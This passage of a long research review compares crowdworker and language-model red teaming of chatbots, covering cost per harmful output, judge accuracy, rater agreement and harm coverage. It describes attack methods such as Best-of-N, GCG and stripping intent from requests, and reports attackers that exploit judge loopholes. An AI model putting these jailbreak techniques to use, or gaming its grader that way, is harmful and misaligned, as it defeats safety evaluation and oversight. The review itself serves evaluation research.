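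Users could type into a chat window or send messages with a program, for which Dreadnode supplied sample code. The researchers counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users succeeded in 47.6% of the cases they worked on entirely by hand and 69.5% of those in which they used any automation. Of the cases with automation, 160 were fully automated and had a success rate of 76.9%, while 187 mixed automated and manual sessions and had a rate of 63.1%. These 347 cases make up only about 5% of the total.

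Mulla and colleagues inferred from the records whether users had automated their attacks, because users had not been asked. They first counted sessions with more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated, and sessions with ten or fewer messages as manual. For less obvious cases, they used a classifier and two language models, and counted a session as automated if either language model labelled it that way. They acknowledge that this probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

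A more serious problem is that these rules partly measure persistence. A user who lost interest after three messages would count as a manual failure, but one who sent 2,000 would count as automated and would have had many more chances to succeed. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer across the whole platform, while the most active made 37,698. Only about 2% of attempts worked, so the number of tries mattered a great deal.

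Users who can write a program to attack a model are likely to know more about security. The researchers compared the two approaches on each challenge, and automation did better on most of them. This makes it less likely that users who automated their attacks had chosen easier challenges, but it does not account for their skill or determination. Randomly assigning similar users to work with or without automation would separate the effect of automation from the effects of skill and determination.

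Mixed cases may have had a lower success rate because many users started by hand and wrote a program only when a challenge proved difficult, so the rate does not show that combining the two approaches is a bad idea. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out. They also report that on some challenges requiring creative reasoning, successful manual attempts were often about five times as fast.

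In this study, a program that sends a thousand small variations of a sentence counts as "automated", even if no language model wrote any of them. Each program also had a user who chose the challenge and decided what to try. The study therefore compares people who used programs with people who did not, and its results may be more useful for deciding what tools to give red teamers than for judging whether an attacker model could replace them.

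## What each harmful output costs

A method that rarely succeeds can still be cheaper per success if each attempt costs very little. *TRACE* (2026), which tests attacks that unfold over several turns, defines the cost per success as the average amount spent on each goal divided by the share of goals reached. An attacker who spends $2 on each goal and reaches a quarter of them pays $8 per success. *TRACE* measures the amount in whatever unit suits the attack, such as queries, so comparing people with machines requires converting both to money first.

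A developer also has to allow for false alarms and repeats, which calls for a longer formula:

cost per useful failure = total cost ÷ (attacks × share flagged × share confirmed × share distinct)

The total cost includes wages or computing, plus checking and preparation. The share flagged is the fraction of attacks that the first judge, a person or a classifier, counts as successful. The share confirmed is the fraction of those flags that a checker agrees with after a closer look. The share distinct is the fraction of confirmed failures from which the developer learns something new. Suppose 1,000 attacks cost $100 in total, the judge flags 10% of them, a checker confirms half of the flags, and two fifths of the confirmed failures are distinct. That leaves 20 distinct failures at $5 each.

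The formula gives an average cost, but each new failure usually costs more to find than the last. Easy failures turn up first, so the share of failures that are distinct falls as red teaming continues.

Confirming a failure can also mean showing that an attack works repeatedly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker must spend to find a reusable jailbreak by multiplying the price of an attempt by the number of candidates tried and the number of attempts per candidate. Finding a jailbreak that works once is easy, but proving that it works reliably is expensive because it takes many attempts. A sensible attacker therefore tries each candidate a few times and fully tests only the promising ones. If a full test takes 200 attempts, fully testing 100 candidates takes 20,000 attempts, while trying each candidate eight times and fully testing the best five takes 1,800.

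### The crowdworkers' bill

Ganguli and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, so each self-rated success cost about $4.30 to $5.40 in wages. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour, or $2 per attack at two sets an hour.

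According to the paper, the crowdworkers cost $60,000 or more, and engineers' time and the computing needed to train and run the models raised the total at least tenfold. If the total was $600,000, each attack cost about $15 and each self-rated success about $44. Attacker models would not have saved all of this money, because Anthropic would still have had to train and run the assistants.

Checking the attacks also costs money. Anthropic had three people review each of 1,000 conversations and paid them at least $20 an hour. At $20 an hour, three two-minute reviews cost $2, more than the worker earned for the attack. If three people review every claimed success, they confirm 80% of them, and half of the confirmed failures are distinct, each useful failure costs about $16 to $19 before engineering. The review time and both percentages are guesses, but they illustrate how far the cost can rise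 above the starting figure of $4.30.

The crowdworkers' wages also paid for the comparisons between replies that Anthropic used to train its scoring model. A developer who needed such comparisons would have to pay for them separately if a language model wrote the attacks.

### The bill for half a million questions

Perez and colleagues needed 500,000 zero-shot questions to get 18,444 flagged replies, or about 27 questions per flagged reply. Developers pay for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, each question would cost 0.15 cents if the attacker, chatbot and classifier together read 1,000 tokens, mostly the chatbot's long prompt, and wrote 100. The whole set would then cost $750, or about 4 cents per flagged reply.

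If a person paid $20 an hour spends 30 seconds checking each flagged reply, each check costs about 17 cents. Checking all 18,444 would take 154 hours and cost about $3,070, four times as much as producing them. Checking costs more than generation when the share of replies flagged exceeds the cost per question divided by the cost per check, which is 0.9% at these prices. At DeepMind's rate of 3.7%, generation would cost more only if each question cost over 0.6 cents, which could easily happen with a larger model or one that reasons at length before writing.

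A better attacker therefore saves less money than its success rate suggests. DeepMind's most aggressive attacker got flagged replies to 42.3% of its questions, which would cut the cost of generation from 4 cents per flag to less than half a cent. The check would still cost 17 cents, so the total would fall only from 21 cents to 17. Since most of that attacker's questions were variations on one idea, finding each distinct failure would probably cost more than with the zero-shot attacker.

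Grouping similar failures before checking them saves much more. Checking ten replies from each of DeepMind's 100 groups of successful questions would take about eight hours and cost $167. The developer would learn which kinds of failure were real without confirming every example.

On these assumptions, a checked flag costs 21 cents, compared with $4.30 to $5.40 for a crowdworker's self-rated success. The comparison favours the language model because it had an easier task. DeepMind's attacker asked single questions, looked only for offensive language and faced a chatbot with no safety training. Anthropic's workers held conversations about any harm they could think of, and some of the chatbots they attacked had been trained to resist.

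Some automated attacks are much more expensive. As Nasr and colleagues point out, the GCG method tested in *HarmBench* typically takes 500 steps with 512 queries at each step. Producing one string of 20 tokens therefore takes 256,000 queries. At 0.15 cents a query, the string would cost $384.

### When a program does the checking

DeepMind's search for leaked personal details avoided most of the human checking, because a short program picked out replies containing such details and the researchers then searched Gopher's training text for the same details. The last column assumes 100,000 questions for each kind of information.

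| Information sought | Replies containing it | Different items | Items also in the training text | Questions per item in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 | 134 |
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 | 209 |
| US Social Security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 | 3,125 |

The program flagged a Social Security number in about 1% of replies, but most of the numbers were invented. Of the 32 that appeared in the training text, 31 looked fake and one was possibly real. The search therefore found at most one serious leak of this kind, at a cost of about $150 at the assumed prices. That is still cheap for such a finding, but about 1,000 times the cost per flagged reply. Phone numbers also needed some human judgement because around 200 of the 479 belonged to helplines, which the chatbot sometimes gave out appropriately.

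### How false alarms take over

When harmful replies are rare, even a good judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. With 100,000 replies and the same prices as before, the costs would be:

| Harmful replies | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags confirmed | Checking per confirmed failure | Total per confirmed failure |
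|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% | $0.24 | $0.27 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% | $0.53 | $0.70 |
| 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% | $3.87 | $5.53 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the rows, while the number of real failures falls by a factor of 50. In the last row, a checker reads about 23 replies to find one harmful one, and a harmful reply found by the machine no longer costs less than an attack that the crowdworkers rated as successful themselves.

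DeepMind's results may include many false alarms. The classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies to zero-shot questions, so it wrongly flagged at most about 4% of the harmless ones. But if it wrongly flagged 2% of them, over half of the flags would be false, and the attacker would have needed about 58 questions for each real failure instead of 27.

Perez and colleagues suggest having other classifiers or people check the flagged replies. In the last row of the table, a second judge with the same error rates would keep 81 of the 90 real failures and only about 40 of the 1,998 false alarms. The cost per confirmed failure would fall from $5.53 to about $2.10, but nine more failures would be missed. This calculation assumes that the two judges make unrelated mistakes. Judges built from similar models probably share many mistakes, so the real saving would be smaller.

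Automatic judging costs money too. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent developed strategies for attacking language models in two runs that cost $115.85 in total and took about 15.4 hours. Three judge models read every prompt and reply, and this judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending. Writing the attacks cost almost nothing. Testing the finished attacks on another model cost $1 to $3, but this was a static test.

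An attack can also succeed in few attempts because harm is poorly defined. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an attacker model had up to 25 attempts to get forbidden information from OpenAI's o1 models, and it consistently succeeded within a few. One of its first moves was usually to remove any sign of bad intent from the request, after which the o1 model could often answer without breaking its rules. The automatic grader still counted the answer as a success because it was relevant to the original request. The researchers attribute the result to this mismatch between the grader and the models' rules, not to a weakness in the models.

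### Costs before the first attack

The zero-shot attacker needed only a one-line prompt, but training an attacker can take a lot of computing. DeepMind spread its 280-billion-parameter model across 128 of Google's AI chip cores for fine-tuning and across 128 machines for reinforcement learning, where it kept 80% of the model's layers fixed to save memory. GPT-Red needed roughly as much computing as one of OpenAI's large training runs, but Wallace and colleagues give no dollar figure, so outsiders can't calculate the cost of each attack.

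Whether training an attacker saves money depends on how many failures the developer needs. If training costs $1 million and each useful failure then costs 50 cents instead of the $10 crowdworkers would charge, the attacker pays for itself after about 105,000 failures. A developer who wants a few examples of each problem before release won't need that many, but one that generates attacks throughout training might. OpenAI can also spread the cost over several products. It has used GPT-Red's predecessors to train its production models since GPT-5.2.

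Human red teaming has its own preparation costs, such as building an interface and planning how to protect the workers. Some forms of protection also make each attack or review more expensive. Specialists Anthropic consulted advised paying workers for their time instead of for a quota of tasks, because quotas add to the stress of reading harmful material. Anthropic paid reviewers for their time but paid most attackers by the task. Paying attackers by the hour would also have removed their incentive to fill in templates, so more varied attacks might have made up for part of the extra cost.

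Much of the spending on crowdworkers recurs because each new group needs instructions and support. Once trained, an attacker model can be copied and run again for the price of computing, but it needs retraining when its attacks stop working on better-defended targets.

### How the price rises as models improve

Anthropic's workers needed about three attempts for each success they claimed. People attacking newer models have needed many more attempts per success. Zaremba and colleagues describe a campaign in which 40 red teamers tried to make o1-preview break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. OpenAI set the model to five levels of reasoning effort, without telling the red teamers which level was in use, and collected 20 successful prompts at each.

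A success took an average of 11 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. If an attempt takes five minutes and the red teamer earns $20 an hour, the cost per success rises from $18 to $38. The red teamers were experts, so the true cost was probably higher. The averages are imprecise because each level had only 20 successes, and they don't rise steadily across the middle levels.

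The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels. The prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Replaying a prompt costs almost nothing, so a developer can recover some of the expense of human red teaming by reusing old attacks, but the savings shrink as the target improves.

OpenAI paid for success more directly in a later study, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). It asked 127 remote workers to make models break rules such as keeping a PIN secret. Each worker took on ten assignments, which each combined a type of task with one of three systems. For every worker assigned to a combination, OpenAI added $30 to a bounty that the successful workers shared. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the bounty was $510. The only successful worker on a combination could keep all of it, which encouraged people to persist with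 hard tasks and keep their methods to themselves.

Dividing the attempts and the bounty by the share of assignments that succeeded gives the following estimates:

| System attacked | Attempts per assignment | Attempts per successful assignment | Bounty per successful assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 91 | $83 |
| GPT-5 Mini trained to resist such attacks | 52 | 448 | $256 |
| The trained model with a monitor | 43 | 607 | $423 |

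The bounties came on top of base pay. The last column is an upper estimate because it assumes that OpenAI paid every bounty, including any that nobody won. A program checked the results, so OpenAI didn't have to pay reviewers, but a PIN is much easier to check for than a harmful conversation.

*TRACE* rates a defence by how many times it multiplies the cost per successful attack. After training, GPT-5 Mini took about five times as many attempts to attack successfully, and nearly seven times as many with the monitor added. The highest reasoning level in the o1-preview campaign only doubled the cost.

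Public competitions look surprisingly cheap by comparison. Prizes came to about $2.80 per success in the month-long contest of 2025 and about $4.60 in the later three-week contest. About three years earlier, Anthropic paid $4.30 to $5.40 for each self-rated success against much weaker models. The competition figures are low partly because most participants earned little or nothing, and they exclude the organisers' work and the cost of running the models.

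Those averages combine targets with very different costs. The later contest paid about 15 cents in prizes per attempt. At that rate, a success against Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $1.70 and one against Claude Opus 4.5 about $29.

For the best-defended systems, the main expense of human red teaming is people's time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a programme of thousands of hours, and each thousand hours would cost $20,000 even at Upwork rates. The organisers estimated the total hours by dividing the query records into blocks of time and counting the blocks in which each person was active. They chose the block length to match what participants reported in a survey, and they warn that people may have overstated their hours.

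Attacker models also need more attempts as targets improve, but each attempt costs far less than a person's. At 0.15 cents each, 607 attempts cost 91 cents. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 50 hours and earn roughly $1,000. Even if the attacker model needed 100 times as many attempts, it would cost less than a tenth as much as the person.

Published studies rarely report what both methods cost against the same target. Mulla and colleagues come closest, but they report times instead of prices. They found that successful manual attempts were often faster on challenges requiring creative reasoning, but people were not necessarily cheaper, since a program can run unattended. Cost per success is also undefined for a method that never succeeds. In the nine scenarios where people succeeded and the automated search of Nasr and colleagues failed, a developer would have paid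 for the automated queries and still needed people to find the harmful outputs.

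## How serious the harms are, and who judges them

A count of harmful outputs treats an insult and a working plan for a crime as equal. If one method draws 100 insults from an assistant and another gets it to reveal ten people's home addresses, the second has probably found the bigger problem despite its lower count. Success rates and costs can therefore rank crowdworkers and attacker models only if their successes are about equally serious, and the two 2022 studies give little reason to assume that.

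DeepMind's harm classifier gave each reply a probability of being offensive, which reflects the classifier's certainty rather than the reply's severity. Perez and colleagues list phrases that often appeared in flagged replies, and some are mild. The classifier flagged 82% of replies containing "an idiot" and 59% of those containing "stupid questions". The replies with the highest probabilities included one that called the user an idiot and one arguing that the world would be better off if someone had killed Hitler as a baby. The trained attackers' reward rose with this probability, so training pushed them to elicit replies that were unmistakably offensive but not necessarily the most harmful.

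Some of the more damaging replies the study found were not offensive. The chatbot gave out real mobile numbers and directed users to suicide helplines in the wrong context, which can delay help for other callers. An offensiveness score would be a poor measure of how bad these replies were.

Anthropic's crowdworkers tried attacks ranging from insults to requests for advice on violence. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that requests for advice on violence succeeded more often than attempts to draw offensive language. The average successful attack in their data may therefore be more serious than the average one in DeepMind's search for offensive replies, but neither study measured severity in a way that could confirm this.

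### Anthropic's two measures

Anthropic's first measure was the crowdworkers' rating of their own success, from 0 to 4. The rating depends on what the worker was trying to elicit, so a crude joke and instructions for a weapon can both get a 4. The researchers also asked how harmful the replies were and how easily someone could act on them, which would have come closer to measuring severity, but they saw no clear signal in the answers and left them out of the paper.

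The second measure was the lowest harmlessness score in the conversation. The scoring model rated each reply based on the conversation up to that point. Using the average score instead changed the results only slightly.

The two measures agreed only loosely, probably in part because the worker judged the whole attempt against a private aim, while the score is taken from a single reply. A longer conversation also has more chances to contain a bad reply. The scoring model had also learned to predict which replies people find helpful, so its score does not measure harm alone.

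The training data also limits what the score can mean. Workers only ever compared two replies to the same message. Models trained on such choices usually predict them from the difference between the two scores, s_A and s_B:

probability that A is the more harmful reply = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s_A − s_B))

Adding 5 to both scores leaves this probability unchanged. The comparisons can therefore teach the model which of two insults is worse, or which of two answers about explosives is worse, but not directly whether an insult is worse than an answer about explosives. How the model ranks harms across topics depends on how well it generalises.

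### Disagreement between raters

To find out whether other people would agree with the workers' ratings, Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 finished conversations on the same scale. Half were with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce:

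kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

| Raters | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | success or failure | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement. If raters count 35% of attacks as successful, two of them will agree on about 55% of attacks by chance. A kappa of 0.55 then means that they agree on about 80% of attacks and disagree on about one in five.

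The figure of 0.32 probably understates how well the raters agreed on the five-point scale, because Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the categories and counts a 3 against a 4 as the same disagreement as a 0 against a 4. Still, the raters agreed more on whether an attack had worked than on how well it had worked, and a severity scale needs the finer distinction. Agreement also rose slightly when the attacker's rating was excluded, perhaps because the attacker knew what the conversation was meant to achieve and the reviewers had to guess.

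A narrower question can produce more agreement. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz and then judge only how far the model had complied with a harmful request. The researchers checked 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether a reply was harmful. But a reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

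### Whether the advice would work

Raters can agree and still be wrong about how dangerous an answer is, because the danger can depend on facts that are not in the transcript. A crowdworker without training in chemistry cannot tell a working recipe from an invented one. Ganguli and colleagues describe an RLHF model that made up information for an attacker before refusing to continue. They also found 916 attacks that sought personal details. Some of the addresses the assistants supplied appeared to be invented, and Social Security numbers were difficult to check.

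An offensiveness classifier can miss harmful replies because dangerous advice is often polite. Wan and colleagues ran a toxic-language classifier on 1,040 replies to harmful requests. It flagged three, none of which were among the 48 that their human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. Most of those 48 gave harmful instructions in ordinary language.

An obvious remedy is to bring in specialists. Ganguli and colleagues suggested using outside organisations and letting crowdworkers mark the attacks that need an expert to judge them. But the expert has to know the subject. Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work, yet may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country's history. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), eight practitioners said they used some human evaluation, but they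 chose their annotators in different ways and had no common standard.

Wan and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using different tests for more and less severe requests. For weapons, hacking and serious violence, the model only had to agree and provide steps. For fake news or insults, the reply had to be capable of causing harm, so an obvious joke did not count. The first test lets non-specialists label the most dangerous topics, but it also counts instructions that would not work as successes.

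### Scoring how useful an answer is

Another response was to score how much an answer would help a wrongdoer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began by repeating a jailbreak that another team had credited with a 43% success rate against GPT-4. The replies were mostly vague or incoherent. Their own method, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether the target refused and rate the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates

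score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal scores 0 because it sets "refused" to 1. A fully specific, moderately convincing answer scores (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.75.

To test StrongREJECT, researchers compared its scores with the median of five people's ratings for each of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT overstated harm by an average of 0.01, as did the classifier from *HarmBench*. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success overstated harm by an average of 0.48.

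Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make answers worse. They tried 37 on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. These jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. A method that disguises requests elaborately may therefore have a high success rate but obtain less useful answers than a plainer request that gets through.

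StrongREJECT does not solve the expertise problem, because an answer can be specific and convincing but false. The problem is less serious for its 313 test questions, since a person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. The answers are therefore easy to check, but the questions leave out the specialised knowledge that worries developers most.

Researchers still use the rubric. Under the version in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a judge in doubt must choose the higher rating. This makes sense for a cautious developer but could inflate the scores. For GPT-Red's jailbreak training, Wallace and colleagues used rubrics that measure how close a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer for the rule under attack.

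Both approaches grade an answer against the request that produced it. A perfect answer gets full marks whether the request was for a hateful advertisement or for help with a violent attack. Comparing the two answers would also require weighting each request by its seriousness, and people would have to choose those weights.

### How accurate the judges are

Perez and colleagues preferred their classifier to the one Xu and colleagues had trained on BAD because its F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was much higher (87.5 against 80.8). Its accuracy was slightly lower (84.5% against 85.1%). These figures cannot all describe the detection of offensive messages in the same test set, because the first classifier's scores would require at least 54% of the messages to be offensive and the second's would require at most 46%. Perez and colleagues may have calculated F1 for the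 safe messages instead. The accuracy figures suggest that the two classifiers were about equally good.

Accuracy can itself mislead when successful attacks are rare. Wan and colleagues compared eight judges with one human annotator on the 1,040 replies, and the results for five of them were:

| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |
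| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| *HarmBench* classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |

OpenAI Moderation matched the annotator on 92% of replies but missed almost three quarters of the successful attacks. Labeling every reply harmless would have matched the annotator on 95%.

The errors also affected the two target models unequally. The *HarmBench* classifier missed many fake-news replies from Llama 3, which made that model look more robust than the other. OpenAI Moderation made it look less robust by flagging its refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons. The annotator found little difference between the models. The attack success rate also depended on the cutoff. When one GPT-4o judge rated replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted as a success, but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

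*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges on 2,746 replies, half of which people had rated as harmful, and found that the judges did little better than guessing. On replies to undisguised requests, the *HarmBench* classifier was right 45% of the time for one target model and 58% for another. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

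However, the sample contained only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out nearly all the plain refusals. The results therefore describe difficult cases, and the same judges would do better on a typical set of replies. Wan and colleagues similarly found that all eight of their judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but that 39 of the 48 successes were among the other 112. Automatic judges are good at recognising refusals and much less reliable on the replies that determine the success rate.

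Language-model judges can do well when the question is specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a language model decided whether a reply contained one particular violation from a written rubric. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between pairs of human annotators. The test covered only 90 replies, but it suggests that part of the disagreement in other studies comes from vague definitions of harm.

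### Attackers that exploit their judge

An attacker that learns from a judge's scores can raise those scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their work at OpenAI, where automatic judges both rewarded the attackers and helped evaluate them.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an experiment on mathematics problems in which the judge accepted any answer written outside the usual answer box, even a wrong one. A model in training began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model, which the researchers had not primed to write answers of this kind, produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. These results suggest that an attacker has to stumble on a loophole often enough to learn from it. Rewarding an attacker for novelty might therefore make exploitation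 more likely, because the attacker tries more kinds of prompt.

Even an attacker that learns nothing can benefit from a judge's errors by trying many times. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the reply the judge rates most harmful. Some of those replies will be false alarms. The researchers therefore multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed were harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

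The same researchers followed several attacks as they were refined and found that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat. They suspect that refinement made the attacks better at exploiting the judges. But the judges' scores did not rise consistently either, so the evidence is stronger for the effect of many tries than for attacks becoming better at fooling the judges.

Some trained attackers seem to have avoided the problem. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant examples of it and credit their detailed prompts and varied judging criteria. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) calls exploitation a fundamental challenge, but its researchers tested their attacker with a different judge from the one used in training, and human ratings agreed substantially with the automatic scores. A second judge is a useful check, but it may make some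 of the same mistakes as the first, so people still need to read a sample.

Anthropic's crowdworkers had little reason to exploit a judge because their pay did not depend on success, but people competing for prizes do have a reason when a program or model decides who wins.

### No common scale for both methods

No published study appears to have rated crowdworkers' conversations and a language model's attacks on the same severity scale. DeepMind applied the same classifier to both sets of questions, but the classifier measured only the probability of offence. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people only on whether their attacks succeeded.

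Souly and colleagues came closest when they used StrongREJECT to score the 37 jailbreaks on the same 313 requests. Some of the jailbreaks came from websites, and attacker models wrote others. The most effective used attacker models, and the best method averaged 0.74 against GPT-4o. Most of the others scored far lower. But the jailbreaks from websites were static, while PAIR, one of the leading automated methods, is adaptive. The researchers did not use Anthropic's attacks as test questions, partly because those are whole conversations.

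Fixing the requests in advance also meant that severity could differ only through the quality of the answers. In open-ended red teaming, a crowdworker or an attacker model also chooses what to ask for, and in practice much of the severity depends on that choice. A direct test would have raters compare successful conversations from both sources, including pairs on different topics, without knowing which source produced which conversation. Specialists would check any technical advice.

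## Which topics and kinds of harm each method reaches

The choice of what to ask for also limits which failures a method can find. In DeepMind's study, Perez and colleagues ran their classifier on the questions as well as the replies. Of the offensive replies, 84% followed an inoffensive question when the zero-shot attacker wrote the questions, compared with 26% for the crowdworkers' questions from BAD. The attacker model mostly found ordinary questions that the chatbot answered badly, while the crowdworkers mostly found provocations that it failed to handle. Reinforcement learning made the attacker more provocative. Even with the weakest drift penalty, though, at least 55% of the offensive replies must have followed an inoffensive question, because 42.3% of the replies but only 18.9% of the questions were offensive.

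### Harms that a single reply does not reveal

Someone chatting with an assistant usually cannot tell whether a passage in its reply is original or copied. Perez and colleagues could check because they had the text DeepMind used to train Gopher. Among the replies to their 500,000 zero-shot questions, they found 1,709 that shared at least 13 consecutive words with the training text. In 821 of these, the copied words occurred only once in that text, so a model can memorise a passage it has seen in only one place. Only 393 replies put the copied words in quotation marks. In one reply, the chatbot presented a blogger's favourite books as its own favourites.

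These 1,709 replies copy training text, though many may be harmless, since a 13-word match can be a well-known saying. Anthropic's crowdworkers would have had little chance of recognising the harmful ones. Ganguli and colleagues list copyright among the harms that experts had identified when testing an image generator but that their own study neither uncovered nor considered. DeepMind could detect copying because it had the training text, and a developer with that text could run the same search on replies to crowdworkers.

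DeepMind's researchers also used the training text to interpret the 3,206 replies containing phone numbers that they got from 100,000 questions. The chatbot sometimes gave helpline numbers correctly, especially those that occurred more than 1,000 times in the text. When a number occurred fewer than 100 times, the chatbot almost always used it in the wrong context, for example as its own number. Seventy-two numbers occurred exactly once, and some of these were real mobile numbers. A similar search for home addresses found only one, apparently invented, and the researchers concluded that the risk was low. But their program recognised an address only if it included one of 20,000 listed cities, so it may have missed some.

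Bias is even harder to see in a single reply. If a chatbot insults white men, the question may have invited the insult, or the chatbot may insult everyone. To show that it treats one group worse than another, a tester has to ask the same questions about both and compare how often the replies are offensive, because that rate depends heavily on wording. The most effective of DeepMind's question templates drew offensive replies more than half the time, so a group that happened to get more templates like that would seem to be treated worse even if it wasn't.

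Comparing groups also takes many questions. Suppose a chatbot is offensive in 5% of its replies about one group and 8% of its replies about another. With independent questions, a tester needs about 1,050 replies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the 31 groups that DeepMind listed, that comes to about 33,000 replies, nearly as many as the attacks in Anthropic's whole dataset. Matched questions reduce the number somewhat, but the work is still tedious for people and easy for a machine.

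A program can produce matching questions about different groups without a language model, by swapping the group names in human-written questions. The language model's main contribution was to suggest groups that nobody had listed. Perez and colleagues found that the chatbot, though often offensive about majority groups, spoke favourably of Jainists, Sufi Muslims and "people with strong moral values". Few testers would have thought of the last group. The classifier may have caused some of the differences between groups, though, if it tends to flag any mention of certain ones.

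### Phrases missing from BAD

37 of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies from DeepMind's chatbot appear nowhere in BAD. Perez and colleagues made a similar list from the attacking model's questions, and 35 of those 100 phrases never appear in what the human participants in BAD wrote. The second list is better evidence about the attackers because it can be used to compare what the model and the humans asked, rather than how different chatbots talk.

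The two lists show that the attacker model tried wording that the crowdworkers had not used, but they don't show that it found new kinds of harm. The phrases mostly identify subjects, such as "invisibility", which the chatbot chose as a superpower because it would help with spying. BAD already contains many insults, so an insult in unfamiliar words would not be a new kind of harm.

The attacker model generated 500,000 questions, while people wrote about half of BAD's 78,874 messages. The larger collection would contain some phrases missing from the smaller one even if both covered the same topics. A fairer test would compare samples of equal size.

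### What Anthropic's crowdworkers tried

Anthropic's crowdworkers chose their own topics, so their attacks show what people think of when asked to make an assistant misbehave. Ganguli and colleagues used their largest model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, plotted the conversations on a flat map with similar ones close together, and labelled the clusters by hand. Some clusters were predictable, such as attempts to get discriminatory or offensive remarks. Small clusters also covered animal abuse and subtle ways of eliciting misinformation. Another cluster contained 916 attempts to obtain personal information, about 2% of all attacks.

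For a more systematic count, Anthropic's reviewers attached up to two of 20 topic tags to each of the 1,000 conversations they read. The five most common tags were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Of these, attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour had the highest success rate, perhaps because they are subtler. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. Workers may have focused on abusive language partly because the instructions asked them to make the assistant obnoxious and offensive as well as harmful.

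The reviewers also often used the tag "Other". Anthropic had based its tags on published lists of harms, content-moderation guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations in its own data, but many attacks did not fit. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to be comprehensive. Some reviewers may have chosen "Other" because they were unsure, so its frequency does not show how many categories were missing.

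### What the crowdworkers missed

Ganguli and colleagues observed no attempts to make the assistant write harmful code, although the models were trained partly on Python programs. The red-team data also lacked the role-play attacks that Anthropic's own staff found, in which they asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character.

The workers' backgrounds may explain the lack of code attacks. Asking for malicious code is easier for someone who knows what such code can do, and the researchers think domain experts might have tried it. Role-play requires no special knowledge, but the workers had less reason to discover it because about 70% of their attacks were on plain or prompted models, where simpler requests often worked.

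Of the 115 US workers who answered the demographic survey, 94 described themselves as white, ten as Black, three as Asian and one as Hispanic. 106 reported no disability. Such a group may not think to test for stereotypes about other people, or may not recognise them in a reply. The survey was anonymous, so it cannot show whether this happened.

### Measuring coverage with keywords

Radharapu and colleagues tried to measure coverage directly. They counted how often terms from AART's model-written lists of dangerous activities, text formats and regions appeared in its own prompts and in other collections. The figures below are matches per 100 prompts:

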